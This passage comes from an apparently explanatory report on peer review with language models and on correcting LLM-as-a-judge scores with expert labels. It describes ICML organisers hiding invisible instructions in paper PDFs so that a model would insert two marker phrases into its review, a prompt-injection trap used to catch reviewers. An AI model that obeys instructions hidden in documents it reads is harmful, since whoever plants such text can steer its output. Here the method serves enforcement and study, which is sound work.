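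Authors could insist on the conservative policy, and reviewers stated which policy they preferred. *Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review* (Kim, Deng and colleagues, 2026) reports two experiments within these limits. In the first, of the 16,877 papers whose authors allowed the permissive policy, the organisers moved a random 10% to the conservative one. In the second, they randomly assigned 1,920 reviewers who would accept either policy to one or the other. Kim and colleagues then compared the two groups' reviews of the same 940 papers.

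| Outcome | Papers under the ban | Papers under the permissive policy | Difference between reviews of the same paper (permissive minus ban) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepted | 27.0% | 26.5% | – |
| Average score (1 to 6) | 3.31 | 3.32 | +0.002 |
| Reviewers' confidence (1 to 5) | 3.57 | 3.55 | +0.004 |
| Length in characters | 3,383 | 3,633 | +199 |
| Quality rating (−2.5 to +2.5) | −0.05 | +0.03 | −0.007 |

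Permission made almost no difference to decisions, scores or confidence. Reviews under the permissive policy were about 7% longer in the first experiment and 5.5% longer in the second. Area chairs, who oversee the reviewing, rated them slightly higher in the first experiment but not in the second. Half of that difference disappeared when Kim and colleagues adjusted for length. They also cite an experiment at NeurIPS 2022 in which people rated reviews higher when the experimenters had padded them with useless text.

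The experiment tested the effect of permission to use a model, and many reviewers broke their assigned policy. In an anonymous survey afterwards, 22.5% of respondents under the ban said they had used a model. Of those under the permissive policy, 91.5% said they had used one, and 36.5% reported at least one forbidden use. Only about 7% of reviewers responded, and the survey excluded reviewers the organisers had already caught, so the real figures could be quite different.

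The contrast appears much smaller when measured with a detector of AI-written text. The detector classed 48.2% of sampled reviews from reviewers randomly assigned to the ban as fully human-written, compared with 35.4% from those assigned to the permissive policy.

If permission affects scores only by changing whether reviewers use a model, the effect of use is the effect of permission divided by the difference in use. The margin of error for the effect of permission on scores was about 0.07 points either way. Use differed by 69 percentage points according to the survey, so using a model could have moved the average score by no more than about 0.1 points. The detector's estimate of the difference was only 13 percentage points, which would allow an effect of more than half a point. The true difference in use is probably in between, since a reviewer can use a model to understand a paper without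 leaving any trace in the review.

Even a precise estimate of zero effect would leave the main question open, because reviewers with a model might have rejected more flawed papers and accepted more good ones without changing the average score or acceptance rate. The experiment could not count corrections and wrong overrides because nobody had a list of which papers deserved acceptance. The permissive policy did not allow reviewers to ask the model to judge the paper, so the experiment provides little evidence about experts who have seen a model's verdict.

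### Catching reviewers who broke the ban

*On Violations of LLM Review Policies* (Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues, 2026) describes how the organisers enforced the conservative policy. They put invisible instructions in each paper's PDF telling a language model to include two particular phrases in its review. Software picked the phrases at random from a list of 170,000, and a person checked every review that contained both.

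The trap caught 795 reviews by 506 reviewers who had agreed not to use a model. ICML deleted these reviews and rejected 497 papers linked to 398 of the reviewers, who were reviewing because they had submitted papers. Agarwal and colleagues put the chance of even one false accusation at about 1 in 10,000. But the trap mostly caught people who gave a model the whole PDF and pasted its answer into the review. It flagged about 1.5% of reviews under the ban, far below the rate of use in the survey.

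*Information Transit Got the Wrong Man* calls the exercise absurd. It points out that only 74 people answered the final survey behind the policy, and predicts that reviewers will check for hidden instructions next time. It also argues more broadly that adding rules makes reviewing more mechanical, and therefore easier to hand to a machine. Punishing people who broke an explicit promise seems fair, but the essay is probably right that the trap won't work for long. A ban can't guarantee that a conference gets unaided human judgement, and researchers running an experiment can't assume that people in the unaided group worked without a model.

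The next experiment, at NeurIPS 2026, will directly record how reviewers use a model. For each paper, volunteer reviewers are randomly assigned to one of three conditions: no assistance, an open-ended conversation with a model, or a conversation with more structured guidance. According to NeurIPS, the system logs all the reviewers' questions and the model's answers, and area chairs assess the reviews without knowing the condition. No results had appeared by late October 2026.

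This design should show how reviewers use a model and whether guidance helps. But it still relies on area chairs' opinions of the reviews, and reviewers in the unassisted condition could use another model.

### Too much trust and too little

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's advice without checking it enough. A reviewer may approve a bad patch because a model approved it. A reviewer who works through a model's list of faults may also stop looking for others.

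An expert who accepts every verdict makes no corrections and no wrong overrides, so the pair scores the same as the model alone. Automation bias therefore can't push the pair's score below the model's. The expert in the opening example, who lowered the score from 90 to 86, overrode too many correct verdicts and would have done better by accepting every verdict. Telling such experts to be more sceptical of the model could lower the score further.

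Automation bias can make an expert and a model together perform worse than the expert alone, or keep them from doing better than either would alone. Suppose the model gets 10 changes wrong, and the expert, working unaided, would have judged 8 of them correctly. With the model's verdict on the screen, the expert corrects only 5, so the team makes three more wrong decisions than it would have without the model's advice. The team won't notice this unless someone has measured how the expert performs unaided.

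The conditions for automation bias are common in technical work. An expert who checked the 830 approvals in the earlier example would read about 40 sound changes for every defective one. The expert might naturally read less carefully after the first hundred, especially with twice as many pull requests as before, like the reviewers in He and colleagues' study.

It is less clear how often technical reviewers defer to a model. Among the ICML reviewers who used one, 83.7% said they had checked its output very or extremely carefully. However, people are poor judges of their own carelessness, and one respondent admitted that the model had sometimes influenced them "to change the final judgment".

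### Remedies for automation bias

An expert who reaches a verdict before seeing the model's can't copy it. The ICLR tool followed this order, providing comments only after the reviewer had submitted a full review with scores. Average scores barely changed, which is consistent with reviewers keeping their own judgement. But every reviewer wrote first, so the experiment doesn't show what would have happened if the comments had come earlier. This order also loses most of the time savings a model could offer. However, a team that keeps both the first and the final verdict can count how often the advice helped and how often it did harm.

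Another remedy is to show experts the evidence for a verdict but not the verdict itself. Research on explanations offers only mild support for this. In the 2024 review by Vaccaro and colleagues, neither explanations nor statements of the AI's confidence had a significant effect. In the 2026 analysis, explanations were associated with larger gains over people alone, but this finding was exploratory. A fluent explanation can persuade an expert of a wrong verdict as easily as a right one.

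Evidence that the expert can check, such as a failing test, is more promising than an explanation, but a model can supply it only for a fault, not for an approval. Requiring evidence also limits what the model claims. The ICLR tool had to quote the paper before saying that a reviewer had misunderstood something, so it rarely said so.

Planting known faults tests whether experts are paying attention. In an experiment at a machine-learning conference, cited by Kim and colleagues, only one of 79 human reviews mentioned a flaw that the experimenters had inserted. A planted fault that the model has approved is especially useful because it shows whether the expert will contradict the model. However, these studies used planted faults to measure detection and did not test whether people read more carefully when they expect planted faults.

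The measurement also needs a fair number of planted faults. A reviewer who catches 12 of 20 has a detection rate of 60%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from 36% to 81%. The planted faults should be about as hard to find as natural ones. In OpenAI's study, people found the inserted bugs harder to spot than the natural ones. A software team must also remove every planted fault before the code goes into use.

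Experts also check poorly when they run out of time or patience, and limiting the number of flags addresses this. At ICLR, reviewers who received fewer comments adopted a larger share of them, although reviews that attracted many comments may have differed in other ways. OpenAI's study shows the drawback of a limit, since shorter critiques caught fewer bugs. A sensible compromise is to rank the flags by how much harm each fault would do and show the most serious first. If the ranking is right, an expert who stops early misses only the least serious ones.

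None of these experiments tested any of the four remedies by itself. For code and proofs, checkable evidence seems the best place to start, because it makes the expert's work faster and safer. Asking for the expert's own verdict first takes too much time to do in every case, but is reasonable for a random sample. Planted faults can then show whether either measure is working.

### An experiment on expert sign-off

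A team that already uses a model as a decision aid could find out fairly cheaply whether its experts improve the decisions:

1. The model gives a verdict on several hundred new artefacts, and the team records it.
2. Experts with their normal workload see the verdict, examine the artefact and decide.
3. Where an expert has overridden the model, two other specialists examine the artefact thoroughly, with tests or a proof checker where possible. They don't know which verdict came from the model. A third specialist settles any disagreement.
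4. The team counts the corrections and the wrong overrides, and weighs each by its cost.

The specialists can skip every case where the expert kept the model's verdict, because the decision would have been the same without the expert. If experts override 14% of verdicts and are right on 5 of every 14 overrides, as in the opening example, the team needs about 680 cases for an 80% chance of detecting the harm, but the specialists would have to examine only about 95 of them. An experiment that compared two separate groups of cases, one with experts and one without, would need about 1,000 cases in each group and a reference verdict for every case.

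To measure automation bias as well, the team could hide the model's verdict on a random share of the cases, then compare how often experts are right with and without the verdict when the model is wrong. This would take more work, because the specialists would also have to find the mistakes that the expert and the model both made. Planted faults that the model missed would provide some of these cases with less work.

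The experiment should run for months, because experts who have just received a new tool and know they are being studied will probably check it more carefully than they will after a year of mostly correct verdicts. The experiment would also work better for patches and proofs than for conference papers. Specialists can often establish whether a patch is defective, but the two NeurIPS committees disagreed on almost a quarter of papers, and a third committee's opinion would not show which of them was right.

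## How many expert judgements a model judge can save

A team that uses a model judge to estimate an average, such as the share of a system's benchmark answers that are right, still needs some verdicts from experts (expert labels) to correct the judge's systematic errors. When the system is at least as good at its task as the judge is at judging it, the judge saves at most half of the expert labels the team would otherwise need, and usually fewer.

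### The judge's bias

Let b be the system's true score, the share of its artefacts that experts would accept. Let p be the share of good artefacts that the judge accepts (the true positive rate), and q the share of bad artefacts that it rejects (the true negative rate). The judge's average score counts the good artefacts it accepts and the bad ones it accepts by mistake:

judge's score = pb + (1 − q)(1 − b)

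Subtracting b gives the judge's bias:

bias = (1 − q)(1 − b) − (1 − p)b

The first term is the share of false acceptances, which raise the score, and the second is the share of false rejections, which lower it. If the two are equal, the bias is zero, however many mistakes the judge makes.

In the earlier example of 1,000 code changes, b was 0.90, p was 0.90 and q was 0.80, so the bias is 0.02 − 0.09, or −7 percentage points.

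The same judge can overrate one system and underrate another. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, give the example of a judge that accepts 90% of correct answers (p = 0.9) and rejects 70% of incorrect ones (q = 0.7). This judge overrates systems with a true score below 75% and underrates those above it. A system with a true score of 50% gets 60%, and one with a true score of 95% gets 87%.

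### Two systems in the wrong order

A judge can put two systems in the wrong order if p and q differ between them. *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier* (Dorner, Nastl and Hardt, 2024) shows that this can easily happen when the systems are better than the judge.

Suppose a judge marks answers to 100 true-or-false questions by comparing them with its own, 80 of which are right. Systems A and B both get those 80 questions right, but A gets 5 of the other 20 right and B gets 15.

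| | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers | 85 | 95 |
| Right answers that the judge accepts | 80 | 80 |
| Wrong answers that the judge accepts | 15 | 5 |
| Judge's score | 95 | 85 |

Each time a system is right where the judge is wrong, the system loses a point, so the ranking is reversed. The example assumes that both systems are right wherever the judge is right. Dorner and colleagues cite earlier work which found that real classifiers come close to meeting this assumption.

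They also tried a more realistic case with MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge on which Llama 3 70B answers 79% of questions correctly. When they used its answers as the key to mark the ten best models on a public leaderboard, the ranking changed a great deal, though it did not fully reverse.

A high agreement rate does little to ensure that a judge ranks systems correctly. Dorner and colleagues prove that a judge with 85% agreement can overstate or understate a system's score by up to 15 points. Without further information, a team could therefore trust the judge's ranking only for systems more than 30 points apart. For systems two points apart, the judge would need 99% agreement. A judge with low agreement can still rank systems well if its errors are random. One artificial judge gave the correct answer only 60% of the time and a random wrong one otherwise, yet it ranked the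 MMLU models almost perfectly.

### Solving for the true score

The simplest correction comes from epidemiology, where Rogan and Gladen published it in 1978 for estimating how common a disease is from an imperfect screening test. If p and q are known, the equation for the judge's score can be solved for b:

b = (judge's score + q − 1) / (p + q − 1)

Suppose the team in the earlier example now has 10,000 code changes, 90% of them sound as before, and can pay experts to label 200.

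1. The judge scores all 10,000 changes and accepts 83%.
2. Experts label a random 200 and find 181 sound and 19 defective.
3. The judge accepted 164 of the 181 sound changes, so p is about 0.906. It rejected 15 of the 19 defective ones, so q is about 0.789.
4. The formula gives (0.83 + 0.789 − 1) / (0.906 + 0.789 − 1), or about 89.1%.

The denominator is Youden's J, the factor by which the judge shrinks differences between systems. Dividing by it restores the differences but also enlarges any error in p, q or the judge's score. An error grows by a factor of 1.4 when J is 0.7 and by a factor of 10 when J is 0.1.

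The formula can give absurd results if experts have labelled few cases of one kind. *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026) checked whether titles recommended by language models existed in a catalogue. For one film catalogue, only three labelled titles were missing, so q was estimated from three cases, and three of the four corrected scores were below zero. The correction also fails if the judge flags nothing. This happened in a batch described in *Catching One in Five* (2026), where human review confirmed 23 defects but the formula gave a defect rate of zero or less.

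A low flag rate causes a similar problem. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) used a model to judge whether pairs of review comments were similar. The model wrongly matched 3 of 94 dissimilar pairs, so when it matched fewer than 3.2% of pairs, all of those matches could be mistakes. The study set the corrected rate to zero in such cases.

A team that has expert labels could also ignore the judge and report the experts' average. Lee and colleagues worked out when the corrected judge is more precise than that average, assuming an unlimited supply of judge scores. By their formula, a judge with equal p and q can't meet this condition if both are below 85%, and both must be at least about 93% if the true score is 90%. None of the seven judges they tested met the condition on Chatbot Arena, where people vote for the better of two answers, although Claude Opus 4.6 came closer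 than weaker judges. On AlpacaEval, an easier benchmark, even GPT-4.1-mini met it.

### Adding the average gap

Prediction-powered inference (PPI), which Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced in 2023, corrects the score without calculating p or q. It subtracts the judge's average from the experts' average on the labelled sample and adds the difference to the judge's average on everything else. In the example, experts accepted 181 of the 200 labelled changes (90.5%) and the judge accepted 168 (84%), a difference of 6.5 points. Adding this to the judge's 83% on the remaining changes gives a corrected score of 89.5%.

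This has no bias if experts label a random sample of the same work. But the gap is itself uncertain, and if the judge is poor, adding it can make the estimate less precise than the experts' average. A tuned version of PPI avoids this by starting from the experts' average and making only a partial adjustment:

estimate = experts' average + λ × (judge's average on the large set − judge's average on the sample)

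The judge accepted 84% of the sample but 83% of the whole set, which suggests that the sample was slightly better than average. The tuned version therefore lowers the experts' figure by only a fraction λ of the difference. The best λ depends on how closely the judge's verdicts follow the experts'. Here it is about 0.44, which gives an estimate of 90.1%.

| Method | Estimate of the 90% true score | 95% margin of error |
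|---|---|---|
| Judge alone, 10,000 scores | 83.0% | ±0.7 points |
| Experts alone, 200 labels | 90.5% | ±4.1 points |
| Rogan–Gladen | 89.1% | ±6.2 points |
| PPI | 89.5% | ±4.5 points |
| Tuned PPI | 90.1% | ±3.4 points |

The judge alone has by far the smallest margin, but it is the only method whose margin excludes the true value. Rogan–Gladen and plain PPI both do worse than the experts' labels alone. Tuned PPI does better, adding about as much precision as 87 extra expert labels would.

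Part of this ranking holds generally. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) proves that plain PPI is always more precise than Rogan–Gladen in large samples. It also shows that, for accept-or-reject verdicts, tuned PPI is as precise as any method can be without further assumptions.

Lee and colleagues still prefer Rogan–Gladen because it can work when the labelled sample has a different share of good work from the set under test. Suppose the team had chosen a half-defective sample to learn more about the judge's mistakes. With p = 0.90 and q = 0.80, the judge accepts 55% of this sample and the experts accept 50%. PPI would then subtract 5 points from 83% and report 78%, while Rogan–Gladen would still give 90%. PPI is the better choice if the team can draw a random sample from the work it is evaluating. If the team must rely on older labels,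 only Rogan–Gladen might be right, and only if p and q have not changed.

### Separate labels for each system

If a team comparing many systems reuses p and q, experts have to label the work of only one system. In *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, Fiedler (2026) tested this shortcut on two small models, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B, with questions from MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU. Mistral Large was one of the judges.

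On biology questions, Gemma was 4.8 points more accurate than Qwen, but the judge's raw scores put Gemma 12.7 points behind. Rogan–Gladen with shared error rates put Gemma 33 points behind, with a 95% interval from 19 to 49. The judge's J was 0.38 for Qwen and only 0.09 for Gemma, so one pair of error rates could not fit both models. Rogan–Gladen with separate rates for each model gave an interval more than 110 points wide. Tuned PPI with separate labels correctly put Gemma ahead, but by 14.9 points, and its interval excluded the true lead of 4.8.

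Checking whether J differs between systems gives some warning, but a comparison can pass this check and still be wrong. On mathematics, the two models were almost equally accurate and J did not differ significantly between them, yet Rogan–Gladen with shared rates put Gemma 8.9 points behind, with an interval that excluded zero. Tuned PPI did not produce this false difference. Each system in a close comparison therefore needs its own expert labels, which makes the saving per system more important.

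### The factor-of-two limit

Dorner and colleagues found the largest saving that any unbiased correction can achieve. They assume that experts label a random sample and that the correction uses only the verdicts. Count each acceptance as 1 and each rejection as 0, and let r be the correlation between the judge's verdicts and the experts'. The judge can then make each expert label worth at most

1 / (1 − r²)

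labels, however many judge scores the team collects. Tuned PPI reaches this limit when judge scores are unlimited. Roughly speaking, r² is the share of the variation in expert verdicts that the judge's verdicts account for. More judge scores can remove the uncertainty from that share, but only more expert labels can reduce the rest.

Their main theorem shows that r² is at most one half when the judge's agreement rate is at least 50% and no higher than the system's true score. The judge can then at most halve the number of expert labels needed. This condition is typical when evaluating new models, which may well be better at a task than the older model judging them.

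Suppose a system answers 85 of 100 questions correctly and the judge agrees with the experts on 85. The judge then makes as many mistakes as the system, 15. At best, it flags all 15 wrong answers but also 15 correct ones, so half of its flags are wrong. In that case r², the squared correlation between the judge's and the experts' verdicts, is 0.41, and each expert label is worth 1.7 labels used without the judge. In general, the proof limits this value to 2b, where b is the system's accuracy, so it approaches two only as the system approaches perfect accuracy.

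Many judges that look good come nowhere near this. Take b = 0.85, p = 0.90 and q = 0.50:

- The agreement rate is 0.85 × 0.90 + 0.15 × 0.50, or 84%.
- The bias is 0.50 × 0.15 − 0.10 × 0.85, or −1 point.
- The judge's score is 84%, and r² = b(p − 0.84)² / ((1 − b) × 0.84 × 0.16), or about 0.15.

With unlimited judge scores, each expert label counts as 1 / (1 − 0.15), or about 1.18, labels, so 200 expert labels give the same precision as about 236 without the judge. To match the precision of 200 labels, the team would still need about 170. A program that accepted everything would have a slightly higher agreement rate, 85%, but save no labels. The judge's small bias doesn't save labels either, since the team can't know that it is small until experts have labelled enough cases to measure it.

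Dorner and colleagues calculated the limit for real judges on two benchmarks. On MMLU, where the judge's own answers again served as the marking key, the value of an expert label reached two only when leading models judged Llama 2 7B, a much weaker model. In the other cases it was often well below two, and it stayed below two even when GPT-4 judged the weaker Llama 3 70B. On MT-Bench, with GPT-4 as the judge, the value came close to two for some of the six chatbots but never reached it.

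Having the judge, Llama 3.1 405B, give each answer a probability instead of a plain verdict always increased the saving. The saving was still below a factor of two for Claude 3.5, which was stronger than the judge, but slightly above two for Llama 3 70B. All these models are old, but the theorem also applies to newer ones. A better judge saves more only if it improves relative to the systems it judges.

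### Ways round the limit

The limit of two does not apply when judging is much easier than doing the task. If the judge makes a tenth as many mistakes as the system, the limit rises to 20. Luong and colleagues' judge of final olympiad answers has an r² of about 0.95, so each expert label would be worth about 20 labels without the judge, but this estimate is rough because it rests on only nine mistakes. For full proofs, the best of Grayzel's three cheap judges has an r² of about 0.51, which makes each label worth about two.

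Training a specialised judge could have the same effect, as Dorner and colleagues suggest for tasks with plenty of training data. But the training data usually needs labels too, so this makes most sense if the team will use the judge many times.

A third possibility is to divide the work into groups (strata), such as subjects or levels of judge confidence, and have experts label some cases in each. The judge may be better than the system it evaluates in some groups even if it is worse overall. When Dorner and colleagues divided MMLU into its 57 subjects, the judge usually saved more labels within a subject than on the test as a whole. With GPT-4 judging two stronger models, however, the value of a label stayed below two in every subject. With Claude judging the weaker GPT-4, it exceeded two in only six subjects.

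The theorem assumes that a team has to learn the judge's error rates, p and q, from the same expert labels, so the most promising way round it in theory is to know something about those rates in advance. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (Shen, Balashankar and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that finds the values of b, p and q that make all the observed verdicts most likely, while keeping p and q within specified limits. If the limits fix both rates at their true values, every judge score is worth r² of an expert label, and the saving keeps growing as the team adds more scores. In the example with an r² of 0.15, 10,000 judge scores would be worth about 1,500 expert labels, compared with 36 when the rates are unknown.

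More data won't remove the error if the limits are wrong. If the team in that example fixed p at 0.95 when it was really 0.90, its estimate would settle at about 76% with enough judge scores, when the true score is 85%. Fiedler's results show how easily this could happen to a team that borrowed its rates from another system.

Shen and colleagues set the limits from the expert labels, so their method does not depend on outside knowledge. For each rate, they use a range that has a 75% probability of containing the true value. The range is wide when there are few labels. In tests on toxic comments and unsafe chatbot answers, their method reduced the mean squared error by up to about 9% compared with other methods that did not use strata. When they also divided the cases by the judge's confidence, the reduction was up to about 30% compared with the best alternative. These reductions are equivalent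 to about 10% and 43% more expert labels. They are useful, especially for a team with few labels, but much smaller than the gain from known rates.

### Judges that abstain

If a judge is allowed to abstain when its confidence is low, the average score covers only the cases it decided. Dorner and colleagues warn that this biases evaluations if abstention is related to how well a system performs.

Suppose two systems each produce 1,000 patches, and the judge's verdicts are all correct. System A's faults are obvious and system B's are subtle.

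| | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| Good patches | 800 | 700 |
| Patches the judge decides | 1,000 | 750 |
| Good patches among those decided | 800 | 650 |
| Score on decided patches | 80% | 87% |
| True score | 80% | 70% |

The judge ranks the worse system first even though it makes no mistakes on the cases it decides, so a low error rate on decided cases is not evidence that a comparison is fair.

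The team can fix this by treating the undecided cases as a separate stratum. Experts label a random sample of B's 250 undecided patches and find that about 20% are good. The overall score is then 0.75 × 87% + 0.25 × 20%, or about 70%. The sample can be small, but skipping it or assuming that undecided patches are as good as the others would bring back the error.

### Reporting a judged score

Fiedler offers a checklist for reporting judged scores. The following protocol keeps its main points and adds steps on sampling, savings and abstention:

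1. State whether the score is for one system or a comparison, and whether it is raw or corrected. Name the correction.
2. Have experts label a random sample of each system's work without seeing the judge's verdicts. The labelling form in *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* displayed them, which may have pulled the labels towards the judge.
3. Give the number of judge scores and expert labels, and how many of the labelled artefacts were good and bad.
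4. Report p, q and J for each system with confidence intervals. In a comparison, also report the difference in J.
5. Give a confidence interval for the corrected score that covers uncertainty from both the judge scores and the expert labels. If two systems did the same tasks, keep the results for each task together when calculating the interval for their difference.
6. Report the score from the expert labels alone, so that readers can see what the judge added.
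7. Report how often the judge abstained for each system and how the score accounts for those cases.
8. If J is low or differs between systems, make a weaker claim. Do not choose whichever correction gives the most favourable result.

For the 10,000 code changes, such a report would give the share of sound changes as 90.1%, estimated with tuned PPI, with a 95% interval from 86.7% to 93.5%. The 200 expert labels alone gave 90.5%, with an interval from 86.4% to 94.6%. The report would also give q as 79%, with an interval from 54% to 94%, which is wide because only 19 of the labelled changes were defective.
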